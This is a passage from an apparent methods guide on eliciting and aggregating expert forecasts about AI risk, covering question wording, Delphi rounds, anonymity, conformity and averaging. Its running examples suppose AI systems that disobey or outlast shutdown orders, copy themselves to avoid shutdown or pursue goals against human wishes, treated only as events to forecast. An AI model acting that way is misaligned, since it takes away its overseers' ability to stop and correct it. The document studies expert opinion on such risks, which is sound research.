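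The panel question is about theory: "What is the probability that, in December 2029, at least six of nine named judges will vote that the training methods then in common use tend to produce agents that satisfy the conditions of Thornley's theorem?" The organisers would recruit the judges in advance, along with two or three reserves, and publish the conditions and a definition of "tend to". Someone who knew all the facts would know how the nine will vote, so the question passes the test even though the underlying claim is hard to make precise.

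Asking whether judges will endorse a claim comes closer to what researchers argue about than asking about a test result, and it gives the organisers an outcome to score. But much of the claim's vagueness remains, and the judges now have to deal with it. Experts also have to predict the judges' verdict, not just assess the claim. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.3 in the claim, and thinks the judges would endorse it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The researcher should then answer 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Organisers should ask for the researcher's own credence separately, since they can't recover it from the 0.41 alone.

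### How LEAP reported a forecast of a vote

LEAP's first survey included a question of this type. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. In their first report, Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

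In November 2025, readers on a public forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The team corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would if progress were slower. The expert's expected share of votes for "rapid" is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%, which is also the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule. The single most likely share is 10%. A hurried respondent with these beliefs might enter 30%, 34% or 10%.

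At least one experienced forecaster admitted misreading the question, which was more than three pages long including its scenarios. Correcting the report fixed its description of the result, but can't show which question each respondent had in mind. Some respondents also thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while a critic thought even that scenario was wildly optimistic for 2030.

The team had good reasons for asking about a vote. A vote gives them something to score, and it is useful to know what a stubborn panellist expects everyone else to conclude. The team also pointed out that this was one question among many and did not affect the report's main findings. The critics proposed keeping a question about the vote and adding one that asks directly for the expert's own probability.

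LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is clearer, because experts estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But the headline above the result says most experts expect AGI before 2100 and leaves out the vote. Whoever writes the summary should have the exact question in front of them.

### Tasks, occupations and other wording effects

The best-known wording effect in surveys about AI comes from two ways of asking when machines will be able to do everything people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. One version asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when they could do the same for every occupation. Both told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

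The combined forecast gave an even chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The gap already existed in 2016, when the average forecast reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave an even chance of automating all occupations within 122 years.

This is strange, because an occupation is arguably a collection of tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two versions, so differences between the respondents can't explain a gap this large. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the version about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among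 the last to be automated. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupation", or may have considered adoption despite the instructions.

An organiser who had used only one version of the question would have had no sign of a problem. A decision-maker told "2047" would make quite different plans from one told "2116", and neither date can fairly be described as what AI researchers believe.

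The form of the answer also matters. Half of the respondents gave the years by which machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of mastering all tasks. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

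Adding detail to a question can raise the probability experts give when it should lower it or leave it unchanged. AI Impacts asked one random group about the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and another about the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. This is a reason for a shutdown study not to ask for the probability of a single, vividly described route to disaster on its own.

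A survey of 2,778 people can give each wording of a question to a different random group. A panel of 30 alignment researchers is too small for that, but the organisers can ask everyone two versions of an important question on different days, show them any mismatch, and ask which answer they stand by. Once a wording works, the organisers should keep it unchanged. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 follow-up by other researchers reworded key definitions, which means much of its data can't be compared directly with the surveys before and after it.

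### From a belief to three numbers

Most alignment researchers have little practice in stating a probability distribution, so the order and form of the elicitation steps matter. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a widely used procedure for group elicitation. Experts first get some training in probability and a practice problem. They then declare any interests in the outcome and the evidence they are relying on, which reminds them of what they know before they commit to a number.

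The expert next gives numbers, starting with the extremes. In SHELF, the minimum and maximum come before the median and quartiles. An expert who starts with a best guess of 2% for the rate of disobedience is likely to build a range by moving a little to each side of it. Starting with the extremes makes the expert think about how the result could be surprisingly low or high before choosing a central number.

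A strict minimum and maximum are not much use for a percentage, since a cautious expert can always say 0 and 100. For the test question, organisers can skip these and ask for the 5th percentile, then the 95th, then the 50th. An expert might answer 0.2%, 15% and 2%, in that order. Cooke's scoring method can use these three percentiles directly.

The conditional and panel questions need only one number each, because they concern events that either happen or don't, and a credence such as 0.3 already expresses the expert's uncertainty.

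The expert then writes down the reasons for the answer, including what would make it wrong. From these, the organisers can spot misreadings of the question that they would miss from the number alone. For example, if someone explains a forecast of 15% by saying that models often finish the current step before stopping, the organisers can check whether the protocol counts that as a failure. They can also see when two experts have reached the same number by different arguments. LEAP's first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of reasons, far more than most teams can read closely, but a panel of 30 answering three questions might produce only 20,000.

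Finally, the organisers check the numbers and read them back in another form. Williams and colleagues describe giving experts feedback as statements about probability, such as "You think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the model will disobey in more than 15% of trials. Is that right?" Many people who were happy with "15%" will hesitate when they hear this and change their answer.

Answers to related questions also have to be consistent. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to a confirmed shutdown failure by the end of 2036 if AGI is on sale by the end of 2035, and 0.02 if it is not. The overall probability has to lie between those two figures, so an answer of 0.35 would be inconsistent. If the researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will be on sale by then, the overall probability should be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.13.

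Inconsistencies like this are common. In a survey about AI's effects on the economy, the organisers applied the same rule to forecasts of economic growth. They invited economists to review inconsistent answers, and could then use forecasts from 64 of the 69. They did not contact members of the public, and could use only 261 of 401. The medians changed little, which is reassuring for a large survey, but with 12 experts one impossible answer could matter. Organisers should return it to the expert, because they can't know which number is wrong.

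Analysts should also keep the original numbers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points to get a full distribution. This makes the answers easier to average, but the shape of the curve between and beyond the points comes from the analyst rather than the respondent.

### Overconfidence and the four-step format

Even carefully elicited ranges usually miss the true value more often than they should. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 in which experts had answered calibration questions as well as the target questions. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is Cooke's term for well calibrated. (A later section explains the calculation.) An expert can fail because the ranges are too narrow or because they are consistently too high or too low. These studies don't show how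 alignment researchers would do, but an organiser has no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

The four-step question format is meant to reduce overconfidence. For the test question, the expert would give the lowest plausible rate of disobedience, the highest plausible rate, a best guess, and then their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true rate lies between the first two numbers. People seem to find it easier to judge how likely a range they have already given is to be right than to give one that has exactly a 90% chance of being right.

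Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose someone gives a lowest value of 0.5%, a highest value of 8%, a best guess of 2%, and 60% confidence that the range contains the true value. The usual conversion to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The upper end moves from 6 points above the best guess to 9 points above, or 11%. The lower end would move to −0.25%, which is impossible, so the organisers set it to zero. This conversion is only a rule of thumb, and it works badly for rates close to zero.

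The main evidence comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010). In three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 participants, specialists in public health and ecology predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. After conversion to 80% confidence, their ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier studies. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step format works better than one in which the organisers set the level of confidence, but with so few experts the advantage could be anywhere from negligible to large.

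For a study that will score its experts, asking directly for the 5th, 95th and 50th percentiles is simpler and avoids the conversion. The organisers can still use the fourth step by asking, "If you gave twenty ranges like this one, how many would contain the true value?" For 90% ranges the answer should be eighteen, so an expert who says fourteen can see that the range is too narrow and widen it before submitting.

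Practice on ten past benchmark results can also show experts that their ranges are too narrow, although ten questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration precisely.

### Anchors and unpopular numbers

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. A briefing that opens with the 3.6% average failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 will probably draw forecasts towards 3.6%. Withholding the figure would be worse, because some panellists already know it. The organisers should instead give everyone the same table of results for all seven models, without singling out any one number.

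The answer format can also anchor respondents. Rob Bensinger, who surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, criticised a similar survey for offering fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. A respondent might reasonably conclude that low answers were normal. Having respondents type a number into an empty box avoids this suggestion.

Examples can have a far stronger effect. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment in which respondents first saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own median of 5%, because it knows of only one such result and because someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. This is a fair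 defence of the median, but it does not show which form of question gives better answers. A shutdown study that asks about a very unlikely event should try both forms in its pilot.

Experts may also hold back a number because of how it will look. Bensinger suggested that a person who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it probable may sound like a crank. A commenter on the survey recalled giving unusually low probabilities to people who might have been put off by high ones, and noticing this only afterwards. The commenter also once felt uneasy about entering 65% in a survey where respected colleagues would probably say 10%, but did so anyway, partly because the survey was anonymous.

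The size of this effect is unclear. Another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower averages than Bensinger's, which is hard to explain if people mainly conceal high numbers in public. The pressure may also differ between workplaces. At an organisation founded to prevent an AI catastrophe, staff might find it awkward to say that shutdown will probably work.

Anonymity removes the most direct risk of giving an unpopular answer, since no employer, funder or critic can attach it to a name. It doesn't reduce anchoring or overconfidence, and it can't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. It also makes strategic answers safer. In a panel of 20, someone whose credence is 0.3 but who answers 0.9 raises the average by 0.03. Scoring discourages this on the test question, where an exaggerated forecast will soon look bad, but a researcher's credence in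 a theoretical claim may never be scored.

Removing names may not hide who wrote what in a field this small, because colleagues can recognise a favourite argument or an unpublished experiment in the written reasons. The organisers can paraphrase the reasons before showing them to anyone and let each author approve the paraphrase. They also need to know which answers came from the same person, both to check consistency and to score the forecasts later. To do this, they can give each expert a code number and have someone outside the study keep the list of names.

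## Running a Delphi study or a structured debate

Once each expert has given a private answer, the organisers can combine the answers straight away or let the experts respond to each other first. Responding takes more time and makes the answers less independent, but it can correct a misreading or bring someone evidence they had missed. The danger is that the experts drift towards the middle without learning anything, so the panel looks more certain but is no better informed.

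### How the rounds work

Participants in a Delphi study don't need to meet. Suppose the organisers use the conditional question about a confirmed case of an AGI-level system keeping itself running for more than an hour after an order to stop. In the first round, each panellist privately gives a probability and writes a few sentences explaining it. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the answers and explanations. Panellists then answer again and explain why they changed or kept their answers. The organisers repeat this until a stopping rule they chose in advance is met, then combine the last set of answers.

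*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes the usual procedure for eliciting estimates of an uncertain quantity, such as the failure rate on a shutdown test. Experts train, read a shared dossier of evidence, and then state three quantiles and the lowest and highest plausible values.

Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes an older version with four questionnaires. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend it or reconsider it. This draws explanations from the people most likely to have misread the question or to know something unusual. But it also makes unusual answers more work to give, and the quickest way to avoid writing a defence is to move into the middle half. In alignment research, where a minority view may rest on a long argument, asking everyone for reasons, including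 the people at the median, is fairer.

OTexts' textbook chapter *The Delphi method* recommends stopping when the experts' answers vary little enough, usually after two or three rounds, because experts drop out as the rounds go on. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe stopping when the answers have nearly stopped changing. Their rule suits a field with rival schools of thought, because a panel's answers can settle while its members still disagree. An organiser who waits for the spread to shrink may have to continue until one side gives in. For the shutdown question, a reasonable rule would be to stop after the second round if fewer than one in ten panellists changed their answer by more than 0.05, and otherwise after the third.

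### The RAND experiments and later tests

Delphi began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. According to Skulmoski (2007), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer wanted experts to choose American industrial targets as a Soviet planner would, and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that the seven experts, four of them economists, began with answers from 50 to 5,000 bombs and ended with answers from 167 to 360. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* adds that the median rose from 200 to 276 over five rounds. It also points out that the experts could have talked to each other in the week between rounds, and that they may have agreed on a completely wrong number, which nobody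 has been able to check.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested whether agreement brings accuracy by asking questions with known answers. Groups of 11 to 30 university students estimated things like the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and stayed the same on 80, so it improved about 64% of the time when it moved. The gain in accuracy was small, though, and less striking than the fall in the spread of answers.

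Dalkey also compared Delphi with ordinary discussion. Groups of five did better with questionnaires on 13 of 20 questions and better when they discussed their way to a consensus on the other 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, 23 students first saw the group's median and quartiles, which improved their median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes and answered individually again, which improved the median on nine questions and worsened it on eight. Dalkey thought that discussion does harm more often than not, but these results better support the weaker claim that it brings no clear benefit on questions of this kind.

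In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups beat one-round averages in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against groups that talked freely, Delphi won five, lost one and tied two. If the methods were equally good and the studies independent, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The advantage over a simple average is therefore fairly well supported, while the advantage over open discussion is less certain. These counts also don't show how large each win was.

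Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original in important ways, which makes its results hard to generalise. Sackman, also at RAND, had been much harsher in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and saw a possible use for it only as an informal exercise. The 1999 tally addresses part of this criticism, but it can't show that Delphi works for experts arguing about systems that nobody has built.

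Dalkey found that groups whose members read each other's reasons improved no more than groups that saw only numbers. In one experiment, the answers were best in the second round and got worse afterwards. These results are discouraging because exchanging reasons ought to be what makes a second round worthwhile. But they may not apply to alignment researchers, who can point to theorems and experiments, whereas few students can have much of a reason for a guess about telephones in Africa.

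Asking for ranges looked more promising. In an experiment without a control group, 30 students gave quartiles instead of single numbers, and the second round improved the median on ten questions and worsened it on only one, the best result of the series.

### Learning from the group or following it

Dalkey described a student's second answer as pulled towards the truth, but much more strongly towards the median. The further the first answer was from the median, the more it tended to change.

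This can improve an average even if nobody learns anything about the subject. Dalkey noticed that students who kept their first answers, the holdouts, had tended to be more accurate than those who changed, the swingers. Say ten researchers forecast the failure rate on a shutdown test, and the true rate turns out to be 3%. Six holdouts average 4% and four swingers average 14%, so the group's mean is 8%. If all the swingers simply move to 8%, the new mean is 5.6%, which is closer to the truth. All they learned was that other people disagreed with them. (The median is harder to shift in this way, because it changes only if somebody crosses it.)

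The benefit depends on the holdouts, who keep their answers between rounds, being better informed than the swingers, who change theirs. That is plausible for almanac questions, where someone who has no idea of the answer has no reason to hold out. In a public controversy, the holdouts may be whoever has already defended a position in print. If they are wrong, the swingers will move the mean towards the holdouts' error. Bolger and colleagues note that the most dogmatic members of a freely talking group can sway the rest.

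Anonymity removes only some of this pressure. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, even though it is a poor guide to expertise, and that the majority view still strongly influences them. Organisers can at least keep job titles and stated confidence out of the feedback.

An expert whose estimate is 0.05 and who learns that most colleagues are near 0.3 has some evidence of having missed something, so moving towards the group can be reasonable. But the organisers already have the colleagues' answers and intend to average them, so an expert who moves for this reason alone gives them no new information and makes the panel look more unanimous than it is. In Dalkey's experiments, second-round answers were further from the truth than their narrow spread suggested.

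To tell learning from following, organisers can record who moved, in which direction and for what stated reason. This is how five researchers might answer the conditional question before and after feedback that shows a median of 0.30:

| Researcher | First answer | Final answer | Stated reason | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | Nobody else was this low | Followed the group |
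| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | Had counted delays of a few minutes | Misread the question |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | None | Unclear |
| D | 0.20 | 0.45 | Had not known that one model's failure rate rose to 23% without a signature check | Learned of new evidence |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | Nobody had answered the argument about training | Read the others' reasons and rejected them |

D's change is the most convincing, because someone who only wanted to join the group would have stopped near 0.30. B moved towards the median, as someone following the group would, but had a good reason. A's change deserves less weight. The panel's mean rose from 0.39 to 0.43 but would have stayed at 0.39 if A had kept the first answer, so the organisers should report both figures.

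Stated reasons are not fully reliable, because people don't always know why they changed their minds and some will find a respectable reason for joining the majority. One check is to have panellists read the reasons without any numbers and revise their answers, then see the numbers and revise again. Changes at the first step can't be a response to seeing the median, although panellists may get a hint of it from a long list of reasons on one side. Dalkey suggested telling each person only where they stand in the group, say at the 90th percentile, which leaves them no exact number to move towards.

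Once a question resolves, the organisers can also check whether people improved their answers by changing them, which Bolger and colleagues call "virtuous opinion change". In their forecasting experiment, group size affected how often people changed their answers but not how much the answers improved. Frequent changes between rounds are therefore not a sign that a panel has learned a lot.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

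*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how a team based at MIT used Delphi to compare the risks of AI. The team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through direct invitations, recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

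The team asked about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also rated how vulnerable different groups and industries are, and judged who is responsible for addressing the risks.

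Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings and anonymous written comments, which a language model had summarised. One summary, on AI that pursues its own goals, covered both the experts who expected severe harm and those who doubted that AI has goals at all. Panellists could open the 12 original comments beneath it. Summaries are sensible when there is more text than busy people will read, but they can make one person's objection look widely shared or make it easy to miss. A shutdown study with 30 panellists could show everyone the original comments.

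In the business-as-usual scenario, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. For AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to the shutdown question, mitigations lowered the mean by 8 percentage points to 9%. The panel thought AI users and the affected public were the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

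Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. That threshold is much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity, which LEAP's median expert gave a probability of 1% or less by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as panel means that summarise what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists in AI risk, not people with forecasting records, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

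The means also hide a wide spread of estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

The paper does not analyse how answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the experts learned from the feedback, whether it brought their answers closer together or whether it had no effect. To save effort, the team pre-filled the later rounds with each expert's earlier answers. This probably helped keep 79% of the panel to the end, but it makes unchanged answers hard to interpret, because leaving them alone was also the easiest option. Organisers who pre-fill answers could ask panellists to tick a box confirming that they have reconsidered. The MIT team has released its data, which may allow others to study how answers changed.

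The written comments exposed one ambiguous question. Some experts took the risk to "AI welfare and rights" to mean harm to AI systems and others took it to mean harm to people, so the team left it out of the main charts. Saeri and colleagues say that Delphi serves partly to remove artificial disagreement like this, so that only genuine disagreement remains. For disagreements that Delphi cannot resolve, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the points that divide them.

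### Asking for conflict

A Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreement, since it is used for policy questions, which may have no correct answer to converge on. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on one run in mid-2024 to explore the future of AI regulation in Europe. Of the 203 people invited from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 participants.

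The first round asked separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. A single agreement scale would have obscured the difference between the two. For example, 86% of respondents thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely. A shutdown study could ask both questions about a legal requirement for an independent off switch, since a researcher may badly want the requirement but doubt that any government will impose it.

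Ojanen and colleagues then broke with Delphi custom. They used the first round to write new questions about specific policies, told panellists only its general findings, and let new people join. Only 12 of the original 22 panellists returned, making up 63% of the second panel. These changes helped widen the range of views, as intended, but the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind. An organiser who also wants to track changes of mind could keep two or three questions identical across the rounds and analyse the returning panellists separately.

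Even a study designed to find disagreement needs a definition of agreement. Ojanen and colleagues reported "high" consensus when at least 80% of answers fell in two neighbouring categories on a five-point scale. By that rule, the panel agreed that severe safety restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely" in the next few years, although 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral midpoint. For alignment questions, printing the whole distribution of answers would be clearer.

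### Discussion with a private final answer

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts talk openly but are never asked for a joint answer. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. Each expert investigates the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then see each other's estimates, discuss them by email or in person, and make a second private estimate. The organisers aggregate these second estimates, usually with equal weights. Ecologists often combine the protocol with the four-step question format, as in a study with 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

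Discussion is especially useful for clarifying wording. Someone on a call about the conditional question might ask whether a leaked memo counts as confirmation by the developer. The organisers can settle this for everyone in a minute, whereas a Delphi panel might take a whole round to notice the problem. Participants give their final estimates privately, so those who said little or lost the argument can keep their own view.

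The drawback of a call is that people know who is speaking, and a junior researcher may not want to contradict a possible future employer. The facilitator can show the first estimates without names and ask the whole group to think of reasons for the highest and the lowest, so nobody has to reveal that either was theirs. Dalkey's 23 students followed much the same sequence of private answers, discussion and private answers, with little benefit. But a question about telephones leaves little for discussion to clarify.

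With 30 researchers, the organisers could run three separate discussions of ten, which would give more people a chance to speak and also test for conformity. If the groups start with different medians and each settles near its own, the members have probably just conformed to their group. If all three groups move in the same direction after discussing the same piece of evidence, the evidence is a more likely cause than conformity.

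### What debate did to views on AI risk

Almanac questions give people no reason to defend their first answer, and students moved readily towards the group. Debates about AI risk have gone very differently. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with experts on threats to humanity and rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for forecasting. After months of argument their views had barely converged, and they were furthest apart on AI. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. (A later section takes up the accuracy of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts.)

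After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

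The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed about a fifth of the gap, nearly all of it through the concerned group's change, but the debate may have caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers had also picked people for their strong disagreement, and people with extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again. A comparison group that answered twice without debating would have helped to separate these effects.

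Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. They also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

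The institute traces part of this to more general beliefs. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Eight weeks of discussing AI is unlikely to change such beliefs.

### How much the cruxes explained

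The participants also searched for cruxes, defined in this project as questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of the two people the institute used as the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

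There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers, so five percent doesn't necessarily mean failure. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their credence on average. In one of the institute's examples, a person with a 25% forecast sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of its absence, which would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 25%. If two people agree on how likely the event is, the same holds for both of them, so the expected gap between them does not shrink, provided the more worried person remains so.

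A crux can therefore narrow a gap on average only if the two sides disagree about the crux itself. Suppose a concerned researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find a model that can avoid shutdown. The researcher's forecast is 25%, and it would rise to 29% if they found one and fall to 9% if they didn't. A sceptic thinks the chance of the finding is 20%. The sceptic's forecast is 1%, and it would rise to 3% with the finding and fall to 0.5% without it. The gap between the two forecasts is now 24 points. It would widen to 26 if testers found such a model and shrink to 8.5 if they didn't. An outsider who thinks the two results are equally likely should expect a gap of about 17. Organisers looking for cruxes should start with near-term events that the two camps forecast differently.

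The sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress would have changed few minds. These differences are more useful to a funder choosing experiments than the small movement in the medians. A convincing demonstration that a model resists shutdown may do a lot to persuade sceptics who are not persuaded by theorems, and years of tests without such a demonstration should reassure some of those now worried.

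Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers would suggest surprising new evidence, though deference could also play a part. A study that runs for several years should therefore ask panellists who change their views along with their colleagues what evidence persuaded them.

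## Combining answers by simple averaging

Suppose that, after their last round, five researchers put the chance that a shutdown safeguard fails in its first year at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The average of these answers can be 10%, 18% or 31%, depending on which type of average the organisers use.

The mean is the sum divided by five: 156 / 5 = 31.2%. The median is the middle answer, 10%.

The third average is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the five answers become 1/99, 1/19, 1/9, 1 and 9. The organisers multiply these and take the fifth root, because there are five researchers. The product is 1/1,881, and its fifth root is about 0.221. Dividing 0.221 by 1.221 turns the odds back into a probability, 18.1%.

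All three methods treat the researchers equally, but they could lead to different decisions. If a $15 million backup would prevent a laboratory from losing $100 million in a failure, the backup is worth buying when the probability of failure is above 15%. The laboratory would buy it if it used the mean or the geometric mean of odds, but not the median. Organisers who choose the method after seeing the answers are therefore in effect choosing the decision.

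### When each average makes sense

The mean is the right choice if only one researcher's probability should be trusted and nobody knows whose. Each researcher then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one to trust, so the probability of failure is 31.2%, the same as the mean. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that no unreliable answer can move the mean very far. If the researcher who answered 1% had said 0.01%, the mean would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

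A reader of the post replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. Another reader imagined asking ten people for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine judge from the length of the sequence that it must be about 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same in both examples, so the organisers could not use a formula to decide whether to believe the nine or the one, and would have to read their reasons.

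The researcher at 90% could have said 51% or 99.9% without changing the median, so the median protects well against careless or strategic extremes. It is less dependable when a panel splits into camps. Nobody in the example answered between 10% and 50%, so if the researcher at 10% dropped out, the median would jump to 27.5%.

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains that log-odds measure strength of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person's log-odds after seeing evidence are their earlier log-odds plus a term for how strongly the evidence points one way. If the researchers all started from the same view, the result is what someone starting from that view would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

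The geometric method gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. In the thesis's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither finds anything. Each assigns a probability of about 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Together they have almost ruled out the first two beds, but the simple average gives the third only 50%. The geometric method, applied to all three beds at once, gives it about 95%.

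That is sensible if the people who are nearly certain have seen more of the evidence. A reader of the post in favour of the mean ran a simulation in which experts all follow the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities, because the experts who had followed the evidence for longer tended to give more extreme answers. Among alignment researchers, an extreme answer may instead reflect temperament or loyalty to an argument. If the researcher who answered 1% had answered 0.01%, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 18% to 8%. A single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever everyone else thinks, as Williams and colleagues point out for the equivalent method with distributions.

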